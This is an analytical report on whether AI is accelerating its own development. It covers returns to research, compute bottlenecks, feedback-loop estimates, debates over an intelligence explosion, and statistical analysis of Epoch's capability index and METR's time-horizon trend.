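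The calculation also assumes that AI has fully replaced human researchers. Suppose instead that new AI tools double research effort once, in a field with λ = 0.4 where efficiency was steadily doubling every nine months. The growth rate immediately rises by 32%, but diminishing returns then erode the increase, and more than half of it is gone after 18 months. Efficiency ends up 1.74 times as high as it would have been, growing at the old rate. Because AI can cause a temporary acceleration like this one, METR's attribution of most of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI is compatible with returns to research above or below 1.

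### The dispute about experiment compute

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a thousand AI researchers sharing one cluster may mostly wait for results. Economists represent this by combining labour L and experiment compute E into a single measure of effort. With equal weights,

effort = [½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits total effort. If σ is zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions. The table shows total effort if AI multiplies labour while compute stays at 1.

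| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how far a company shifts from people to compute when compute becomes relatively cheaper. The estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute as the input, but −0.10 (standard error 0.18), effectively zero, when they counted the number of frontier-scale experiments that the compute could run. As frontier models grow, each full-size experiment needs more compute, so a company can own far more chips without being able to run many more such experiments.

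The two results imply opposite futures, and which one to expect depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models. If they are, AI researchers could work around a compute shortage by testing ideas on small models. The finding that some algorithms help mainly at large scale suggests that this often won't work. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping once training compute stops growing. They also give a reason to doubt it, which is that developers have been buying more chips every year and so have had little incentive to look for algorithms that work well without them. The historical record may reflect which algorithms researchers looked for, and a large AI workforce with fixed compute might look for different ones.

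Even the middle case, σ = 1, makes a takeoff much harder. Each input's weight then equals its share of research spending, and one estimate puts compute's share at about two thirds. If AI multiplies only the remaining third, λ/β has to exceed 3 rather than 1 for a takeoff. An analyst who estimates λ/β at 1.2 and concludes that a takeoff is likely is assuming that compute for experiments doesn't matter.

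Whitfill says the analysis also assumes an AI that can perfectly substitute for human researchers, and notes that substantial self-improvement could occur before such an AI exists.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The returns to research are easiest to estimate from a field's history, by dividing the growth rate of its efficiency by the growth rate of its effort. The best data come from chess, where the developers of Stockfish, an open-source program, estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into equivalent computing time and measures effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it just over one standard error below the threshold of 1.

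Epoch AI had only one average growth rate each for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, and it measured effort by the number of publishing authors. The median estimates all exceed 1, but none significantly. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole US economy is about 0.25. Software seems unusually responsive to research, which is why economists take the possibility of a software-driven takeoff seriously.

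Forethought published two analyses in 2025, one by Eth and Davidson and one by Davidson and Houlden. Tadepalli lists their results alongside estimates by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
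| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include values below 1, and all the estimates come from periods when computing power was also growing fast. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, and Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may have helped researchers find better software. If so, these estimates attribute to research effort some progress that was due to better chips. The estimates also mix different kinds of efficiency. The vision figures concern the computing power needed to train AI, while the feedback loop depends on how much research a given stock of chips can do, and therefore on the computing power needed to run AI.

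### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself with AI doing only part of the research. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of efficiency growth

A strength above 1 means the acceleration is self-sustaining. The calculation uses 1 for the returns to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, it uses 6.5 ECI points for each increase in efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of the natural logarithm). The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching Anthropic's researchers from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make their research at least 15%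 more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

The best available comparison suggests a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and human labour is only one input to research.

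However, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on numbers that could easily be wrong. Using the tenfold yearly efficiency gain from Epoch AI's newsletter instead of a tripling would raise the returns to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7% a point, below the estimate of 9%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months, and the calibration largely leaves out this growth.

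An average over 16 points also obscures any recent change. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 17% and the loop would now be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a METR (2026) note about the model, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a first draft and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

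### Two conditions instead of one

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A takeoff requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips across more tasks, and total effort stops growing.

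Efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07, barely above the efficiency condition's threshold of 1.

For capability, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than compute. Tadepalli then uses the distribution of long tasks in METR's collection to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that humans still do. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold. That distribution is based on only 15 tasks with measured times longer than four hours, but including tasks down to one hour still gives a return of about 1.4.

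Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its range of uncertainty, 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress takes off | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of a takeoff. The figure is close to half mainly because the central estimate for efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. The simulations are more useful for identifying the main source of uncertainty, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a takeoff occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. A takeoff occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

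Tadepalli's model omits experiment compute. Counting it as a research input raises the growth of effort and lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80, so the omission could decide the result. The model also represents AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, which could bias the result in the other direction.

This result is compatible with the loop strength of 0.56, because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop sustains itself now, while humans still do much of the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends in capability and efficiency continued with fixed compute and staff.

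### The sceptical case and the replies

The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply a factor of only 1.8. With their other inputs unchanged, Naam's range corresponds to researchers becoming 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 ECI points, instead of the four times in their figures. This overlaps with the low end of the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in METR's survey. Kwa's estimate of more than 2 times would mean the loop needs to be at most about 3.5 times stronger. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how far to trust engineers' reports of their own productivity.

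Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. The last point follows from the standard model, in which AI can take over a growing share of research without visible acceleration if β is large or if developers can no longer double their staff every year. In a later essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains, which amounts to a low λ in the model.

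Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration is the weakest part of the case. Epoch AI had found evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures before Naam's essay, and METR published its estimate for Anthropic afterward, in November. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR's finding as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress dramatically. But a large acceleration can still fade, as the example of the one-time doubling of effort shows, so this evidence is weaker against Naam's claim about a runaway loop than against the claim about acceleration.

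Patel's main argument is a forecast that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that automated research will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. If that happens, measurements of how much AI helps human engineers will become a poor guide, because humans will no longer limit the pace of research. Diminishing returns and the supply of compute for experiments will still limit progress, and Naam doubts that even fully autonomous research would produce runaway acceleration. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this reduces their productivity. The dispute depends partly on how soon models gain those abilities, and past productivity data cannot settle it.

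In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) questions whether discussions of AI safety should centre on this dispute. The dispute still matters for forecasting capabilities, because the two sides expect very different trends after the next few doublings.

### Telling a feedback loop from other causes

A feedback loop, a new paradigm such as a better training method, and a rise in spending can all increase capability, but they should affect other measures differently.

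| Evidence | Feedback loop | New paradigm | Rise in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls back as the easy gains run out | Little change |
| Growth of training compute | No change needed | No change needed | Rises before capability does |
| Timing | Follows the use of better AI inside the developer | Follows a discovery | Follows purchases of chips |
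| Other developers | Speed up when they have similarly strong AI | Speed up when they copy the method | Speed up if they spend more |
| Effect of taking AI tools away from researchers | Large slowdown | Small slowdown | Small slowdown |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Developers keep methods secret, so a new paradigm may stay inside one company for some time and be mistaken for the effect of that company's better AI. Spending can also be part of a feedback loop, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this economic loop separately and expect it to be slower, although a growing company can already use it. An analyst who removes the effect of compute from the trend will therefore miss acceleration through revenue, though they can still detect acceleration through software.

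A feedback loop can also speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit of research. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process four times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.6, but even making it free would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing models run faster, and least with new model designs. Gains that spread from easily checked work to model design would be better evidence of a lasting loop than further gains in easily checked work.

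A developer could test the loop with internal experiments instead of waiting for years of trend data. It could give its newest model to some research teams at random while others kept the previous one, and measure the difference in research progress per ECI point. It could also ask managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, a survey that Cunningham and colleagues propose as an easier substitute for an experiment. If doubling the researchers would help little without more compute, then adding a large supply of AI researchers would probably help little too.

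## Combined benchmark scores and the 2024 change of pace

The tests and growth models described so far need a measure of capability that stays informative for years, and a single benchmark rarely does. Models typically go from failing almost every question on a benchmark to answering almost all of them correctly within a few years, sometimes within months. Scores near either end of the range don't distinguish between models. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Likewise, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

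The ECI gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It uses an equation from Ho and colleagues:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α describes how similar the benchmark's questions are in difficulty. If α is large, the questions are about equally hard, and scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. The table gives the scores for two invented benchmarks with a slope of 3.

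| Capability C | Easier benchmark (D = 1) | Harder benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% |

Capability rises by the same amount in every row. Someone who saw only the easier benchmark would conclude that progress nearly stopped after the third row, while someone who saw only the harder one would conclude that it suddenly accelerated there.

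Two benchmarks can be put on a common scale if some models have been tested on both. A model that scores 95% on one and 5% on the other shows how far apart they are in difficulty. Researchers can then compare a model tested only on the easier benchmark with one tested only on the harder one.

### How the index is fitted and why its units are arbitrary

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the fairly steady rise found in the leading scores over time is not built into the method.

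The equation has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one original unit worth about 24 points. An ECI score of 160 therefore doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 80. The choice of scale doesn't change the ratio between two rates of improvement, so an analyst can still compare the pace in two periods.

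A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places from images. Because the index weights benchmarks rather than individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to real scores. The bend fell in April 2024, when the leading models' pace of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a slope ratio of 1.95.

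Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the published scale with 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 were record models. It tried 5,000 candidate dates and required the two lines to meet.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
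| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The date is the weakest of these results, with an interval seventeen months wide. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and those scores affect the estimate of the earlier pace.

The break in the trend is only borderline significant, even before allowing for the small sample. Adding the bend lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which means it removed about 40% of the residual sum of squares. With 17 models, that gives an F statistic of 9 to 10 for the change in slope. This would be convincing if the break date had been known in advance, but Epoch AI searched for it across the middle 80% of the sample, which raises the 5% threshold to roughly 9.

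Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times, and the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. This tests how stable the result is, but not how often the method would find a break where none exists, because the resampled data already contain the suspected break. The acceleration also appears in other measures, which is stronger evidence that it is real, though this agreement is weaker evidence if those measures share a flaw.

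### Eight curves and four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether a bend fits the data better than other shapes. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, the machine-learning test with five attempts and no outside tools. For each measure, it fitted eight curves of score against time.

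| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or one with a bend if the BIC favours it | At most one lasting change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
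| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at date t₀ |

Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways to check that the results didn't depend on how it selected models. The first kept only models that set a new record, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series that filled the days between records, either by holding each record flat until the next or by drawing a straight line between them.

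A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which means fitting each curve to the earliest models, measuring its errors on later ones, then adding an observation to the fit and repeating the process. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI then repeated the comparison many times with a little of the data removed, and counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of the repeats as nearly as good.

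The three measures that accelerated were the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models described the scores best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, which has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, a single straight line described the scores best.

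On each of the three accelerating measures, several other faster-than-linear curves forecast nearly as well as the best one. The choice of curve matters a lot for the question of takeoff, because progress continues at a new constant pace after a jump and a change of slope, while a hyperbola goes to infinity on a particular date. Data up to early 2026 couldn't reliably distinguish the two.

The winner may also owe some of its advantage to hindsight, because cross-validation protects against fitting noise but not against choosing candidates with knowledge of what happened later. Epoch AI's first forecasts for the ECI use data up to June 2024, and nobody really forecasting at that time would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

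### What could have caused the change

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

The release came five months after the estimated break and after the end of the 90% interval. The mismatch may come from requiring the two lines to meet, since a jump can then push the estimated break earlier. Epoch AI puts the later trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. Lines fitted to the record-setting models in its data are about 5 points apart in September 2024 and cross around February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster growth could therefore easily produce an apparent break in spring.

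Reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration, because the scores of non-reasoning models also began to rise faster. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had a year earlier. Between April 2024 and February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose by 10 points, or about 11 points a year. Some of this contrast could be measurement error, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. The non-reasoning trend is also a poor guide to what would have happened without reasoning models, because developers moved effort away from non-reasoning models.

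The 2024 acceleration is the best documented in public benchmark data. AI assistance is very unlikely to have caused it, because the leading models that spring had time horizons of less than ten minutes in METR's data.

If reinforcement learning was the main cause, the faster pace might be temporary. Developers scaled it up from a low base, so early increases added little to total training compute. If it takes 1% of a model's training compute, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Longer reasoning has a similar problem, because users pay for the extra computation every time they run the model. Both constraints should slow progress at some point, but the public trend was still straight in June 2026, 21 months after o1-preview.

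The timing of chip purchases matches the 2024 acceleration less closely. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in new capacity was therefore slowing when capability began improving faster. The 2023 surge could still have contributed with a delay, since developers need time to install chips and train models on them.

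Alternatively, progress may have sped up mainly on tasks like those in the three accelerating measures, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* goes further and argues that progress in measured domains is merely continuing. It says developers commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks nearly identical to the tests. That would make high scores less impressive, but it would explain an acceleration only if the practice became much more common or more effective around 2024.

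Measurements on practical work also suggest lower capability than the index does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and gets figures 33 times as long as OpenAI's own measurements on internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, since it only shifts the line on a logarithmic scale. But Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would mean that capability on real work is growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply.

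The 2024 break may also have come mostly from one company. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and then dominated the record series, so the industry's trend followed OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but they show one of about the same size, roughly twofold, in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this account, with Anthropic's best score rising by about 13 points a year from July 2023 to May 2025 and by about 22 a year from September 2025 to June 2026.

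nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later break is the same expansion of reinforcement learning, arriving a year late. If so, it needs no help from AI coding tools as an explanation. Against this, Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, so the delay would have to be in how heavily it used the technique. The public scores are too sparse to settle the matter.

### Does capability have a unit?

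All these comparisons assume that a point means the same amount of capability at 125 as at 155. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the data cannot establish this. The size of a point depends on the curve σ, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. A different S-shaped curve would keep the models in roughly the same order but change the distances between them. Taken to its limit, the objection is hard to answer, because stretching or squeezing the scale can turn any rising curve into a straight line.

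Lewis also suggests that the 2024 bend could be an artefact of the many new benchmarks that appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Adding them may have tilted the index towards the skills at which reasoning models are strongest. Lewis reran Epoch AI's code and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Without the penalty on large values, they are about twice as steep.

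The same idea could explain why WeirdML shows no bend, since it is a single benchmark whose mix of tasks didn't change. It could also apply to the time horizon, because METR's test combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the leading models moved from the first set to the second at about the time of the break. In that case, the agreement between the time horizon and the ECI would not independently confirm the break.

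A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4%, and Lewis accepts that other reasonable curves would give much the same broad picture. One piece of evidence for this is that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. But that correlation gives little assurance about a change of pace. A line whose slope doubles halfway along has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line, so a bend could vanish without the correlation changing much.

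Steeper slopes on newer benchmarks don't by themselves imply that the scores are wrong either. The equation includes α so that benchmarks can differ in slope. Older benchmarks may also look flatter because most recent models score near the maximum on them. Lewis acknowledges both possibilities and calls the argument far from conclusive.

Comparing companies is a better test of whether the scale is stretched above a certain score. If it were, every company's trend should steepen when its models pass that score. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both climbed from about 127 to 143 between early 2024 and mid-2025, but only OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024, so stretching can't be the main explanation. A tilt towards reasoning is still possible, because it would favour whichever company had moved furthest towards reasoning.

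The tilt is a plausible worry. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software version. Six points is about five months of progress at the recent pace, so changing the mix of benchmarks could shift a model's score by the equivalent of months of progress. Refitting the index on the same mix of skills before and after 2024 would be a natural check, but few benchmarks are informative across the whole period.

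The 2024 break is good evidence that models began improving faster on the mathematics and programming tasks that developers test most. The factor of 1.85 shouldn't be read as a measure of how much AI progress sped up in general. Quantities with real units, such as hours of work, money or the compute needed to match an older model, are safer for that purpose.

### The public trend in late 2026

A straight line fits the scores of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data from September 2024 to June 2026 well, typically missing by about one point. The table extends that line to November 2026.

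| Release | Model | ECI | Straight line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | +6 |

Scores up to June 2026 show no sign of the ever-steepening curve that a takeoff should produce. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That score is about five months ahead of the earlier trend. The record rose 11.5 points in the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which would be 27 points a year if that pace continued.

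This is the most interesting reading on the public index since 2024, but it came just after Epoch AI changed how it calculates the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For instance, it gives Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, but individual scores can move more. Lee's analysis had put Astra at 166, three points below its score in November.

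Perfect scores are a further weakness at the top of the scale. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the way they are treated affects the results. The equation never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability unless the analyst replaces it with a lower one. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores, so this choice could matter most for the models that would reveal a new acceleration.

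Bogaart and colleagues call the Fable score "just one data point", which seems right. The six-point gap is too large to dismiss as ordinary scatter, but a one-time jump in level would explain it as well as a change of slope. In the invented index, which rose at nearly the same pace, an analyst who had to search for the date of the change needed about eight months of data for a reasonable chance of detecting a doubling. If the public pace did double in the second half of 2026, the ECI may not show it clearly until well into 2027.

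## The length of tasks AI can complete, and its doubling time

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Unlike the ECI, it has a real unit, hours of human work. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. When AI models solve a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### From human working times to a trend

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors with an average of about five years' experience do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

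Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR (2026) fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, t is the length of the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts 95% success on one-minute tasks, 78% on 15-minute tasks and 22% on 16-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is only 12 minutes.

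The curve averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each record model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon because an error that changes all task lengths by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. For example, METR's contractors probably take longer than staff who already know a project, which makes every horizon too long by a similar factor.

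*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but treated the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors did the harder tasks. If so, the hardest tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

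### How new tasks changed the measured pace

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling seemed to speed up from 2024, to once every three to five months, but that estimate rested on six models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

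In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to METR's collection, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new collection showed faster recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete than the old one did.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
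| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend got steeper because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. In the 640 days between the two releases, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the original tasks, or once every 159 days, and 5.9 times on the revised tasks, or once every 109 days. The measured pace therefore rose by nearly half, although the models had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to its new testing software.

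The revision may also have exaggerated the bend in the long-run trend. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old scores with the new scores of later models. Because GPT-4's scores fell, the combined series rises more slowly up to GPT-4 and faster after it. The revision raised the estimated pace since 2024 from 1.8 to 2.2 times the whole-period average.

METR thinks the new tasks are better overall. If so, the original tasks understated the acceleration. METR attributes the change in trend to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. The revised doubling time since 2023 is just inside the original 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weakly reassuring because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same.

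A mistake in the curve fitting also made the doubling time look shorter. Until March 2026, METR's code included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure from January is probably a little too short.

### Dating the bend

Independent analysts have fitted two joined lines to the time horizons of METR's record-setting models, using software to find the date where the lines bend. One fit put the bend in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon, close to Epoch AI's date for the bend in the ECI. The agreement between the two horizons adds little evidence, because both come from the same two-parameter curve for each model.

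Two lines can easily overfit so few models. The analyst behind the March and April dates compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters less than the BIC does. With 14 models, a bend has to remove at least 25% of the residual sum of squares to be preferred under the AIC, and 31% under the BIC. Neither criterion fully corrects for the search over dates. Another analyst repeatedly removed a random fifth of the models and refitted the lines. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. This check has the same limitation as Epoch AI's resampling of the ECI.

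The scale could also create a bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 entered this flat stretch in 2023, and the leading models had left it by early 2025. Horizons would have risen sharply between those dates even if models had improved at a steady pace, and the apparent bend falls in the same period.

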